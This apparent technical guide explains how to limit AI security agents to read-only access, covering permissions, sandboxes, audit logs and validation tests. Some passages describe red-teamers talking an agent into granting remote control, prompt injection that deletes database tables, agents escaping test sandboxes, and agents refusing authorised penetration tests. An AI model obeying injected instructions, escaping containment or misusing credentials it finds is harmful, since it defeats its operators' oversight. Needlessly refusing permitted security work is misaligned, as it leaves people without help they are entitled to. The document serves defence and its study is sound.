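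A company can avoid such surprises by writing its own list of permissions, but it then has to keep the list up to date. These lists can be long. The scanner described in AccuKnox's *AWS IAM Permissions Reference* uses 403 permissions to list, describe and get settings. According to AccuKnox, none of them allows the scanner to read the contents of stored files.

### Tools, labels and prompts

A company can also limit the agent to read-only tools. *Securing AI Agent Access*, documentation from Qovery, which sells deployment software, describes three ways to do this, which differ in who enforces the limit.

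In the first, the agent connects to a Qovery server that offers only read operations by default. Adding a short setting to the server's web address turns on write operations, so anyone who can edit the agent's configuration can remove the restriction. Qovery recommends also using a read-only credential.

The second is a file in the agent's own configuration that sorts commands into those it may run, those it must ask about and those it may never run. One command can send any request to Qovery's API. It reads by default, but adding a data field makes it write. The file's patterns can't allow only the reads, so Qovery has the agent ask a person every time before running it.

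The third is a credential with a policy that Qovery's servers check on every request, whatever program sends it. This is the strongest of the three, but the credential starts with administrator rights and the policy is its only limit. If the policy allows an action by mistake, there is no weaker role underneath to block it.

General-purpose tools are the hardest to restrict. NVIDIA's testers found that an agent that can write files may be able to run commands without a command line. If it can edit a start-up file or the file that lists its tools, another program may later execute what it wrote. The files that define an agent's tools must therefore be stored where the agent can't edit them.

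The level at which a rule applies also matters. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a rule about clicks and keystrokes makes little sense for an agent that works through a web browser, since the same click can open a page or delete a record. They describe ceLLMate, which checks the web requests the clicks produce instead.

Labelling a tool read-only doesn't stop it from making changes. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, a tool's supplier can mark it as read-only, but the mark is only a hint to the program using it. If the tool has an administrator's credential and its code deletes files, the platform will still carry out the deletion. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that misleading descriptions can also affect which tools an agent picks, and that agents choose persuasively described tools more often.

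Instructions in a prompt have the same weakness. Neither the prompt nor the label appears in the expression for E, so deleting both would not change the account's permissions. NVIDIA's testers routinely got past prompts that told agents to avoid dangerous behaviour. They claimed to be debugging the system or to be administrators, and one agent responded by writing and running a program that gave them remote control of its machine. Sometimes they made several harmless requests before a forbidden one, or asked the agent to install a software package that ran their code during installation. Using a second model to judge each command didn't help much, because installing packages is normal work for a coding agent.

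NVIDIA gives no success rates, and it is not neutral because one of the sandboxes it recommends is its own. But arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If a prompt stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better. A prompt is still useful because it reduces accidental attempts, and the six agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules alongside hard limits.

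### The sandbox and the network

An agent that runs code could attack its own machine or contact an outside server. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide written mainly for coding agents, shows how to confine such an agent. The agent runs in a container, which gives it a separate view of files and network connections. The container's main file system and the code under examination are read-only, but the agent can write to a temporary directory that disappears when the container stops.

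The container has no network connection except a channel to a proxy, a program outside the container that forwards requests only to approved addresses. The proxy adds credentials to these requests, so the agent can use the credentials without seeing them. This prevents the agent from revealing them, but not from misusing them through the proxy.

The guide lists several limits. The agent can send data to any address on the approved list. By default, Anthropic's lighter sandbox software checks an address by the name the agent's program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so code may be able to disguise where a connection is going. Containers also share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there could let code escape. gVisor, one option for stronger isolation, can slow work that opens and closes many files by a factor of 10 to 200, which would affect an agent that reads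 thousands of source files.

Escape is a practical risk with a security agent because it is good at finding flaws. Lbath and colleagues say that containing a system that can find vulnerabilities in its own sandbox is an open problem. They note that agents being tested at OpenAI escaped in July 2026 through a previously unknown flaw.

The sandbox can't replace the access policy, because the agent must reach the cloud platform to read settings, and requests to change them go to the same address. A proxy that filters only by address can't block changes without also blocking reads. A proxy that decrypts the traffic still has to interpret each service's requests, because many cloud services use the same type of web request for reading and writing.

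### Logs the agent cannot write to

The six agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to write files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend running agents in isolation, without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it.

The platform should write the record of what the agent did. The agent's own account helps explain its reasoning but is poor evidence, because an agent that misunderstood or followed an injected instruction may describe its actions wrongly. Microsoft wants each record to show the agent's identity, the role it used, the resource, the action, and the person for whom it acted. It warns that a log of only the model's response is useless for an investigation.

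A read-only agent may well need to read logs, as KubeGuard does to propose narrower permissions. The company should then let the agent read logs but deny it permission to alter them, delete them or switch logging off.

### Testing the restriction

An operator can check most of these restrictions without risking production. The safest place to do so is a separate test account with the same role, permissions boundary and organisation policies, containing a fake secret, a server that does nothing, and a storage area with a fake invoice.

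The operator first uses the agent's credentials directly, without the model, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the agent attempts the forbidden actions. They try one harmless example of each: uploading an empty file, adding a label to the server, changing the storage area's access rule, creating an account, and editing the agent's own role. They also try to read the fake invoice and the fake secret. Each attempt should fail with a permission error. An error about a misspelt name or a missing resource doesn't show that permission was withheld, so the operator repeats the same commands from an administrator's account to confirm that they work with permission.

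Grants that bypass the boundary need a separate test. The operator adds a rule to the fake secret allowing the agent's session to read it, and confirms that the explicit denial still blocks the read. They then run the agent in its sandbox and check that its code can't contact an unapproved address, alter the tool configuration or delete a log entry.

AWS can also simulate a request and report which policy would deny it. According to AWS, one field in the result shows whether the boundary allowed the action. This helps find actions that only one layer blocks, such as stopping a server in the worked example. A real attempt is still worthwhile because a simulation can miss a policy that nobody included in it.

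Testing a prompt this way would be much less informative. If the platform refuses a request once, it will keep refusing that request until somebody changes the policies. But a prompt that fails 1% of the time would still pass all of 300 independent tests about once in 20 attempts.

The last step is to let the agent work normally for a while and compare the permissions it used with those it has. The operator can then remove the unused ones, but with some caution, because an agent takes different routes on different runs and may later need one of them to find an attack path. It also makes sense to repeat the tests whenever a policy changes, including when AWS updates one of its managed policies.

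### What the six agencies and Microsoft advise

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate. They recommended separating duties by defining roles "such as 'Orchestrator', 'Reader' and 'Actuator'", with clear boundaries and delegated authority that expires.

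The agencies don't define "orchestrator", "reader" or "actuator", but presumably the orchestrator plans the work and assigns tasks, the reader examines systems, and the actuator changes them. If so, an orchestrator that can make the actuator do anything effectively has write access, even if its own account has none. The agencies call for strict controls on handoffs between agents and for cryptographic signatures on commands. The actuator also needs limits on what it will accept, because a signature proves who sent a command but not whether a misleading comment in a settings file prompted it.

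The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and from passing authority to others without approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what. In terms of the rule above, an agent must not be able to edit R, B, O, S or D, or the resource policies that grant it access.

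The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. That advice is hard to reconcile with running a read-only agent in production, especially one that examines every access rule in a company. A cautious reading of the guidance would limit the agent to one system at a time, which would make it worse at finding attack paths that cross several.

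Microsoft's advice describes how such permissions can go wrong in practice. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the first task only involves looking. The team later wants the agent to fix what it finds, so it grants more access than the fixes need instead of redesigning the role, and nobody narrows that access afterwards. Microsoft recommends separate roles for gathering evidence and for remediation, with extra approval for actions such as deleting data or changing privileges.

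Microsoft would also accept different tools in place of different roles, but this is weaker because if both tools use the same account, that account can still do everything either tool can. Different roles don't guarantee separation either if a single agent switches between them. The agent could read an attacker's comment while in a read-only role and still have it in memory when it gains temporary rights to make a fix. The agencies' scheme uses separate agents, which at least gives the company a point at which to check what passes between them.

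### Whether there is proof that it works

All of this is advice, and it is fair to ask for evidence. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences against AI systems that find vulnerabilities. They rated least privilege, grouped with the related idea of checking every request whatever its source, as weak. They found that practitioners recommend it, but they found no measured outcome.

Lbath and colleagues rate a defence as weak unless someone other than its vendor has measured an outcome on real software, so the weak grade for least privilege reflects missing evidence, not poor test results. Compartmentalisation, which also limits what an attacker gains from a successful attack, earned a moderate grade because an outcome had been measured. After Google's Chrome browser began isolating websites from one another, reports of one class of flaw fell from nine to two in six months. The grade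 for least privilege also applies to its use as a general defence against attackers, not as a restriction on an organisation's own security agent.

The objection is weak against the narrow claim that an account without write permission can't write directly, since an operator can test that in an afternoon. It is much stronger against the broader claim that companies that restrict their agents have fewer outages or breaches. Supporting that claim would require comparing similar agents with and without the restriction, including the harm caused when fixes were delayed because the agent couldn't make them.

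In NVIDIA's red-team tests, strict rules on an agent's outgoing network traffic slowed attacks and made them less reliable. The testers couldn't connect to the agent's machine directly, so they had to work through the agent, but it sometimes began refusing requests and they had to restart the session. They could still often get credentials by asking for them in the chat. Most of the agents were office assistants rather than agents examining production systems, and NVIDIA doesn't report how much slower the attacks became.

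## Where read-only access still changes or exposes something

A permission policy limits what a system grants by design, but a vulnerability can give access the system was never meant to grant. The rule for effective permissions subtracts denials from grants, which is accurate only if the platform enforces both correctly. If a flaw in the platform lets an account with read permissions make changes, its effective permissions under the rule are still read-only.

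A permission that does more than its name suggests is a bigger problem with a security agent than with most software, because the company chose the agent for its skill at finding such flaws. A capable agent is much more likely than a fixed scanner with an identical account to notice the flaw. The company wants the agent to notice it, since an attacker who took over the account could use the same flaw. But the company needs the agent to report the flaw without using it, and no permission policy can settle whether agents will stay within their scope like that.

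An agent can also cause trouble without exploiting anything. It may send a request that counts as a read but changes something, or come across the password to an account with write access. Some equipment fails when queried, and whatever the agent reads can leak.

### Reads that have effects

A web browser normally uses a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to submit a form. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, quotes the web standard under which GET requests "SHOULD NOT" do anything beyond retrieval. He also quotes the companion standard, which defines "SHOULD NOT" in a way that allows exceptions for valid reasons. A website can therefore delete something when it receives a GET request, and in 2005 some did.

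In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that fetched the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. The software company 37signals soon heard from customers whose pages were disappearing from Backpack, its new organiser. The company's post on Signal v. Noise, *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), explains that the program followed "delete" links and skipped the script that asks users to confirm. Requiring a login did not protect the pages, because the program worked inside the customer's own browser.

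Google had tried to avoid this. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reports that the program ignored links with a question mark in the address, which Google expected in any link that performed an action. 37signals blocked the program within 30 minutes of working out the cause. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, admitted that deletion should technically use a button instead of a link.

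An AI agent exploring a company's internal administration pages could make the same mistake, and limiting it to GET requests helps only if every page follows the convention. Some effects are less obvious than a deletion. One developer commented on the 37signals post that his systems locked a record when somebody requested it for editing, so a program that opened every record would lock everyone else out. Giving the agent an account on the site without permission to delete or lock anything is safer.

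Kubernetes itself misclassified some requests as reads. Each machine in a Kubernetes cluster runs a program, the kubelet, that manages the containers there. Other software can request performance figures or logs from the kubelet, or use it to run commands inside the containers. According to Kubernetes (2026), almost all of these functions used to depend on a single permission, "nodes/proxy". Operators routinely gave monitoring tools the "get" version of it, which looks read-only.

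In early 2026 security researchers showed that an account with this read-only permission could run commands in any container on a machine it could reach. They used a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries data both ways. A WebSocket always begins with a GET request, so the kubelet checked only for permission to "get", not for the "create" permission that running a command should require. The default settings of dozens of widely used installation packages carry this risk, and commands sent this way can go unlogged.

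Patel (2026), in *Kubernetes nodes/proxy GET → RCE*, notes that there is no ordinary patch and that the recommended long-term fix is to use narrower permissions. These have been permanently switched on since Kubernetes 1.36, released in April 2026, so a monitoring tool can be allowed to read metrics and nothing else. But upgrading a cluster doesn't remove the old grants, and the kubelet still accepts nodes/proxy so that existing tools keep working. An operator therefore has to find each account that holds nodes/proxy and replace that permission with narrower ones. Nodes/proxy is too broad even for an agent that only reads. Elastic's *Kubernetes API Server Proxying Request to Kubelet* lists secrets in environment variables, key material and container logs among the things it exposes.

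An operator who tests an agent's account by trying forbidden actions could easily miss this problem, because the test covers only the routes that somebody thought of. Attempts to create an account or edit a role would fail as they should, since those requests don't go through the kubelet.

Tool servers, which pass an agent's requests on to a database or another system, have had comparable faults. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examines a server that Anthropic published as a reference for connecting agents to Postgres, a common database. The server put every query inside a read-only transaction, and Postgres blocks all writes until such a transaction ends. But the server also accepted several statements in one query, and one of them could end the transaction. Any statement after that ran with the full rights of the database login. In Datadog's demonstration, a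 chatbot user claims to be preparing a migration and asks the agent to run a query exactly as written, and the query deletes every table.

The corrected version accepts only one statement per query and closes the connection afterwards. Datadog also recommends using a database login with few privileges, which would have protected the tables even without the correction. Such a login would not have prevented a second attack, which depends on the server reusing connections. An attacker could cut the query time limit to one millisecond, causing other people's queries on the same connection to fail. This requires no write permission and changes no data, but it stops people from using the database.

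A researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's first release, and Datadog reported it independently the following April. Anthropic corrected the source code at the end of May 2025 and archived the project. The packaged version never received the correction, and people were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week that August.

Other servers check the text of the query for writes. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes one that checked whether a query began with "SELECT", the usual word for reading, although other statements could follow. A server from AWS Labs used a list of forbidden inputs. AWS's September bulletin, *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), discloses that the list was incomplete and that a crafted query could modify data. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in lists of prohibitions, where forgetting an entry grants access.

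Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed a worse flaw in the same server. An attacker might be able to run operating-system commands on the machine that hosts the database, even when the server is in its default read-only mode. The flaw affected only customer-managed databases, and only if the server's database role was an administrator or had the right to run programs. Version 1.1.7 fixes both flaws. Both bulletins also recommend giving the server a dedicated database role with only the privileges it needs, so that the database enforces the limit on every query.

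### Credentials that a reader can find

A reader may not need a flaw in the platform if it can read the password or key of an account that can write. To find out how far this could take it, an operator can start from the reader's own permissions, add those of every credential it can read, and repeat until a round adds nothing:

```
Q₀   = E, the reader's own effective permissions
Qₙ₊₁ = Qₙ ∪ the permissions of every credential readable with Qₙ
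Stop when Qₙ₊₁ = Qₙ
```

The set never shrinks and the number of credentials is finite, so the calculation always ends. If the final set includes permission to change production, the account is not really read-only.

Suppose that, on the earlier path from the web server through the settings store to the customer database, the agent is allowed to read the store's contents to check what the server can access.

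| Round | Credential the agent can now read | Permissions added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None beyond its own | Read settings, access rules and the contents of the store |
| 1 | The deployment credential in the store | Update the application; alter the customer database |
| 2 | The web server's temporary credentials, which updated application code could read | Write to the log archive |
| 3 | No others | None, so the calculation stops |

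An account without a single write permission of its own could therefore alter customer records, replace the application and write to the log archive.

Denying the agent permission to read the values in the settings store restores the limit, because the agent then can't read the deployment credential in round 1 and the calculation ends with the permissions it started with. Denying the agent access to the database would not help, because the deployment credential has its own access. The company should probably also remove that credential's right to alter customer records, but if that were the only change, the agent could still update the application.

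The denial costs the agent little, since it can often infer from the entries' names that the attack path exists.

It is harder to know every place where the agent might find a credential. *Read-only agents are still a data leak*, a post by Tyk, which sells software for managing access to services, goes through the permissions of a sample Kubernetes agent that the Cloud Native Computing Foundation promoted. The agent can read descriptions of running containers, their logs and their configuration, but has no permission to create, update or delete anything. It can read a password that a developer has typed directly into a container's environment variables, but if the developer referred to a Secret, the Kubernetes object for storing passwords, it sees only the Secret's name. Applications also print tokens in their logs by accident, and a component for supplying secrets to containers once did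 the same because of a flaw.

A permission can also expose more than its name suggests. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to "list" or "watch" Secrets reveals their contents, just as permission to "get" them does, so withholding only "get" does not protect the passwords stored in them.

The calculation can therefore miss credentials the company doesn't know about. It can also exaggerate the danger from known ones, because a credential may have expired, or the database may accept it only from certain addresses. An operator can reduce these errors by having the proxy outside the agent's sandbox attach the agent's own credential and reject requests that carry any other. This prevents the agent from using passwords it finds, at least with services whose traffic the proxy can inspect.

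### Systems that examination disturbs

Every query takes some capacity from the system that answers it, and some equipment malfunctions when it receives an unexpected query. The clearest examples involve conventional testing tools rather than AI agents, and come from operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as factory machines and pipelines. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) describes two accidents during ping sweeps, in which a tool sends a short message to each address on a network to see which ones answer. In one, a nine-foot robotic arm whose controller was on standby suddenly swung through about 180 degrees. In the other, a production system froze during an inventory of a chip factory's control network, which destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers.

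A third accident happened when consultants hired to try to break into a gas utility's office network strayed into a part of it that was directly connected to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours. Read-only permissions on the office network would not have prevented this if the consultants could still send traffic to the control system.

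The guide's source for these accidents is a 2005 Sandia National Laboratories document, so they are weak evidence of how often scanning disrupts newer equipment. The guide's list also includes serious accidents caused by making changes. In 2008, an update to one computer forced a nuclear plant in Georgia into a 48-hour emergency shutdown. At NASA, a security patch and the reboot that followed stopped a large engineering oven, and the resulting fire destroyed spacecraft hardware. An agent that can't install updates can't directly cause accidents like these.

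Stouffer and colleagues distinguish two ways to look for weaknesses on these networks. Passive scanning analyses existing network traffic to identify devices and their possible vulnerabilities, while active scanning connects to the devices and queries them in detail. Passive scanning spares fragile controllers from unexpected messages, but it detects only what appears in the traffic, so it may miss a controller that sends nothing or a vulnerable service that nobody uses during the scan. Some ways of copying traffic from a network switch can also affect performance. Stouffer and colleagues recommend testing active scanning tools offline first.

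*Safer and Optimised Vulnerability Scanning for Operational Technology* proposes using passive monitoring to decide which active tests are still necessary. Conventional scanners run all or most of their tests, which is often more than an embedded device can handle. An AI agent could also use passive monitoring to choose its tests, but the load it creates is harder to predict than that of a scanner with a fixed list. The agent should therefore not be able to change the limits on what it may send to fragile equipment.

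An agent that reads cloud settings is less likely to disrupt servers, because it queries the cloud platform instead of contacting them directly. But cloud platforms limit how many requests a customer may make in a given time, and an agent that uses up the allowance can delay the company's own deployment software. An agent that queries a live database competes with the company's customers for capacity. Another developer wrote in the comments on Signal v. Noise that Web Accelerator could multiply the load on a site overnight by following links in bulk, even harmless ones. A company can cap the agent's requests per minute, set a short time limit on its database queries, or give it a replica, which is a copy of the database that stays up to date automatically.

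### Disk snapshots

An agent can examine a copy of a server's disk, called a snapshot, without adding load to the server. A strictly read-only role can't create the snapshot, because doing so adds a new object to the company's cloud account. The server keeps running while the snapshot is created, and the data on its disk doesn't change.

Whether a scanner that takes snapshots counts as read-only depends partly on the definition. If the company is mainly worried that an agent will break a live system, it can reasonably make an exception for snapshots. The company should still record the snapshot permission as a write permission and check which others are granted with it, because those can be much more dangerous.

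A scanner normally deletes its disk snapshots when it has finished with them. If its permission to delete covers every snapshot in the account, it can also delete the company's backups. If the scanner runs in a vendor's cloud account, it may need permission to share snapshots outside the company, and sharing the wrong one could expose the whole customer database. Any assessment of what the agent can reach should also include the credentials on the copied disk.

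A company can reduce these risks by giving the snapshot permissions to a small program with no language model instead of to the agent. The program can create snapshots of disks on an approved list, label them as it creates them, and delete only snapshots with its label. It must not be able to add that label to existing snapshots, or it could label a backup and then delete it. The agent needs only permission to read the snapshots.

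### Findings and data that leak

The agent's findings are sensitive even if it never disturbs anything. An attacker who obtains a report on the path to the customer database learns which server to break into, where the credential is, and what that credential can be used to alter. Without the report, the attacker would have to work this out and risk detection. The report remains useful until somebody fixes the path, so slow fixes make a leak more harmful. Collections of such reports are especially attractive to attackers, and Stouffer and colleagues warn that a third party that gathers monitoring data from several organisations may become a target itself.

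The material the model reads can leak too, particularly if the model runs on an outside provider's computers, since all of it then goes to the provider. New Zealand's cyber security agency warns in *Frontier AI* (2026) that using AI as a service may send source code and other sensitive information to the vendor. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations not to rush into using these models before considering security, legal and other risks.

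The New Zealand guidance says the AI should ideally have access only to a testing or development environment. That is hard to reconcile with examining production. It would suit a company that wants to scan its source code, but not one that wants to check its live settings.

A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argues that organisations will need these tools to meet a new standard of defence. It also warns against depending on a few outside platforms, which would have to process source code and system schematics from organisations such as government bodies and critical infrastructure operators. A company that uses the tools can reduce this exposure in several ways, but each is only partly effective.

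One safeguard is redaction, in which a program replaces sensitive values with placeholders before the text reaches the model. If the program always gives the same password the same placeholder, the agent can still tell that two systems share it, and can trace an attack path without learning the password or being able to use it. But the program may fail to recognise a password in an unusual format. It also can't hide the structure of the network without hiding what the agent is supposed to examine. And since the program reads every secret, it needs at least as much protection as the agent.

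Limits on retention reduce how much a later breach can expose, though they don't protect data stolen before it is deleted. The company can delete the raw material after each run and keep a finding only as long as it needs it for the fix and any investigation. The contract should also cover any copies the provider keeps, including those in logs and backups. A stored copy can also reach the wrong person, as happened with Web Accelerator. Hicks reports that Google confirmed as many as five sites on which users had received pages saved under other people's names. According to Google, those users couldn't act as the people named, but they could see pages that weren't meant for them.

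The sample agent that Tyk discusses runs a small open-weight model inside the cluster it examines, so it doesn't need an outside provider. A company that hosts its own model has to secure and maintain the machines it runs on, and may have to accept a less capable model. If the company uses a provider instead, it should find out where the provider processes and stores the data, because the country affects which laws apply and which authorities could demand access.

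Even if the model is hosted in-house, a prompt injection could make the agent send a password to an attacker's website. The sandbox's list of approved addresses blocks that request. But if the model runs at an outside provider, the list has to include the provider's address, so only redaction can keep sensitive material from reaching the provider.

The agent is also allowed to send its findings to a ticket queue, which is often open to many employees. The company could put the full attack path in a restricted report and send each team only the part it has to fix. But each part may look harmless by itself. A team that learns only that a web server can read a settings store has little reason to hurry, so somebody who knows the whole path has to set the deadline.

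## Checking that a weakness is real without touching production

Before a team drops other work to close an attack path, it will want to know that the path is real. An agent that has only read about a system may report a flaw that something else already blocks, such as a firewall whose settings the agent never saw. It may also miss a flaw that shows up only when somebody acts on the system. For example, an old server's remote-management card may still accept the manufacturer's default password. The company's inventory may list the card and its model, but usually nobody knows whether the password works until somebody tries it.

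The longer an attack path is, the less certain it is that the whole path is real. If an agent is right about each link 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole five-link path right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 99% per link, the figure is 95%. Errors probably cluster, because an agent that misunderstands the network will tend to get several links wrong together, so 59% is likely too pessimistic. But a long path still needs more checking than a single open storage area.

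### Four ways to check a finding

In the earlier example, a web server's role can read a settings store, the store holds a deployment credential, and the credential can alter the customer database. The least intrusive way to check this path is to look for other settings that would block it. For the last link, the agent can look up whether the credential has expired, whether the database accepts it only from certain addresses, and whether the firewall lets the web server connect at all. If the agent finds no obstacle, the path could still be blocked by one it didn't think to check.

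This cross-checking only adds a few more queries to production. The main risk is that the agent wrongly dismisses a real flaw. For example, a firewall rule may appear to block the connection when it is actually attached to a different network.

Another option is to simulate an access decision. AWS's policy simulator can work out whether the web server's role may read the settings store, without sending a request to the store. It applies the policies together, so it can catch a denial that an agent reading them one at a time might miss. A result of "allowed" shows that the role has permission to read the store, provided that the operator included every relevant policy. It doesn't show that an attacker could take over the web server, or that the credential in the store still works.

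The only way to find out whether the links work together is to carry out the attack. In staging, an agent can take over the copy of the web server, read the copy of the store and alter a fake customer record. This tests how the software behaves as well as what the settings allow. If the agent crashes the server, the team can rebuild it without any customer noticing.

The agent needs an account that can make changes in staging, so the company has to be sure that nothing there gives access to production. If somebody copied the real deployment credential into the staging store, the test could alter real customer records. The company can check for this with the earlier calculation of what a reader can reach through the credentials it finds, starting from the staging account's permissions.

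The most intrusive option is a bounded live test, the smallest action on production that would answer the question. To check whether strangers can read the invoices, an administrator can put a fake invoice containing a random code in the storage area, and a tester can try to fetch it from outside without logging in. If the tester retrieves the code, strangers can read files in that area, and the tester has shown this without reading any customer's invoice. To check whether strangers can also upload files, the tester can try to upload one empty file under an agreed name and, if it works, delete it.

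A person should approve each action after seeing the exact command, its expected effect and how to undo it. The read-only agent can propose the commands, but a person or a separate temporary account should run them. Somebody who has to approve fifty commands in an hour will probably stop reading them closely, which makes approval a weaker safeguard.

A successful live test is the strongest proof available, but only for the action tested and the moment of the test. It can also cause unexpected harm, so a team would normally try the other methods first.

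### The AI Security Institute's exercise

The closest available comparison between reading a system and acting on it comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week sprint in 2026 in which AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams used several frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its research platform. The platform runs on AWS, and engineers define its infrastructure in Python code. The staging copy was completely independent of production and contained no real data.

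The teams assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's command-line access to a virtual machine. From there, the attacker wanted to gain wider permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. The teams tried three methods, each of which took more human effort to set up than the one before:

- For source-code analysis, they pointed a commercial coding agent at a private code repository and asked it to act as a security reviewer. This agent only read.
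- For automated probing, they ran a model as an autonomous agent inside the staging environment. It started with a researcher's access and had to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.
- For human-led testing, a security researcher worked with a coding agent and approved each action before it ran. The researcher pursued the best leads by hand while the model went on listing other possibilities.

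The models rated the severity of their own findings. In some cases a second model then checked and filtered the reports, and AISI's engineers compared the findings with the code and the running system.

Source-code analysis produced the most reports rated high or critical, and also the most noise. An experienced engineer who knew the code found that many of the issues were less serious than the model had rated them, or that nobody could exploit them in practice. Some were the engineers' deliberate compromises, and others were already handled by other code that the model hadn't checked. Source-code analysis was the easiest method to start but needed the most human time, because AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort the reports.

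Both methods that acted on the system found a misconfiguration in how the platform isolated its users. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to reach other users' workloads and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Neither figure includes salaries, though the sorting took a lot of engineers' time.

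The exercise also tested the alarms, because the staging environment had the same detection systems as production. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one, which combined scans of the cloud environment with small sensors on the machines, flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic from staging. An agent that only reads settings could confirm that both systems were switched on, but not that one would raise no alert during an attack. The result also suggests that a company planning a live test can't count on its ordinary alarms to detect when the test has gone wrong.

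### How much of the difference comes from reading

The exercise only partly supports the conclusion that agents that can only read raise false alarms and miss complicated attack paths. The source-code agent could read the repository but not the running system, so it was more limited than an agent that can also read live cloud settings. Some of its false alarms didn't come from that limit. Where the remedy was elsewhere in the code, the agent could have found it by reading further. Where the engineers had deliberately accepted a risk, the agent couldn't have learned this by attacking the system. Somebody would have had to tell it or write the decision down.

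AISI credits the two methods that acted with finding the five-step path, but doesn't say whether the source-code agent reported any of the five steps separately. Since engineers define the platform in code, at least part of the misconfiguration was presumably visible in that code. The probing agent also had a specific target, which gave it a reason to combine weaknesses, whereas the source-code agent was asked for a general review. A source-code agent with the same target might have done better.

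This was one organisation's case study, not a controlled comparison. AISI doesn't publish how many reports each method produced, what share were false, or how often the models found the path. A fairer test would give two agents the same model, target and budget, let both read the code and the live settings, and allow only one to act.

Even so, the exercise gives some reason to think that being able to act helps with long paths. An agent that tries a step learns at once whether it worked and can drop a wrong assumption before building on it, whereas an agent that can only read may make a mistake at the second step and go on to describe three more steps that depend on it.

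### Agents on a live university network

AISI kept its agents out of production, but Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), a Stanford-led team, tested agents on a production network. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, they had agents and human professionals run penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) on the computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 hosts (connected devices) in 12 subnets, five of which testers could reach only through the university's private connection. Most hosts ran Unix-type systems, and the university already scanned for vulnerabilities every month.

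Lin and colleagues paid ten professionals $2,000 each, gave them accounts with a student's permissions and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also tested six existing agents and their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model hands tasks to other agents working in parallel. They ran ARTEMIS in two configurations for 16 hours each, but counted only findings from the first ten hours to make the comparison with people fair.

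| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, added together | 71 | 69 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 11 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 |

The professionals' 69 valid findings covered 49 different vulnerabilities, because several people reported the same ones. Each tester had between 3 and 13 valid findings. Three other agents found nothing, because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo got stuck while mapping the network. Such refusals can hinder a company that wants to validate its own findings.

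The mixed configuration of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, with nine valid findings. It cost $59 an hour, close to the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The GPT-5 configuration cost $18 an hour and had six valid findings. At those rates, ten hours cost about $590 and $182, or roughly $66 and $30 per valid finding. The GPT-5 configuration was cheaper per valid finding, but somebody had to discard five of its 11 reports, and neither price includes the people who supervised the agents.

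The ranking says little about how a read-only agent would have done, because the scoring rewarded attacks. Each finding earned points for severity and for technical complexity. If D is the difficulty of detecting a flaw and E is the difficulty of exploiting it, the complexity score was:

```
D + E       if the tester exploited the flaw
D − 0.2 × E if the tester only verified its preconditions
```

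A flaw with D = 4 and E = 6 therefore earned a tester 10 points for exploiting it and 2.8 for showing that all its preconditions were present. This gap makes sense as a measure of attacking skill, but a company that wants to know what to fix would care much less about it.

Acting on the system didn't prevent false reports either. ARTEMIS has a triage module that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it, but it still reported a successful login with default credentials when the login had failed. The server had returned "200 OK", the standard code for a successful web request, because it sent the agent back to the login page after the failed attempt. A person looking at the screen would have seen this at once. A validation test should therefore require evidence that a failed attack can't produce, like the random code in the fake invoice.

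The agents also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web-based remote console. ARTEMIS examined the same console but reported only minor misconfigurations. Another server was old, and its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its page. The professionals gave up on it, but ARTEMIS broke in using a command-line tool that could skip the encryption check.

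Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 configuration hints about four flaws it had missed. With enough help, it found each of them at least once, which suggests that it had struggled mainly to recognise what to look for, rather than to carry out the attack. If so, giving a read-only agent permission to act would not by itself make up for looking in the wrong places.

### How the university limited the damage

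The university's disclosure policy prohibited destructive and excessively disruptive actions, but the tests could still change production. Testers could restart a machine or service if an exploit required it, and they had to list anything they left behind that needed cleaning up.

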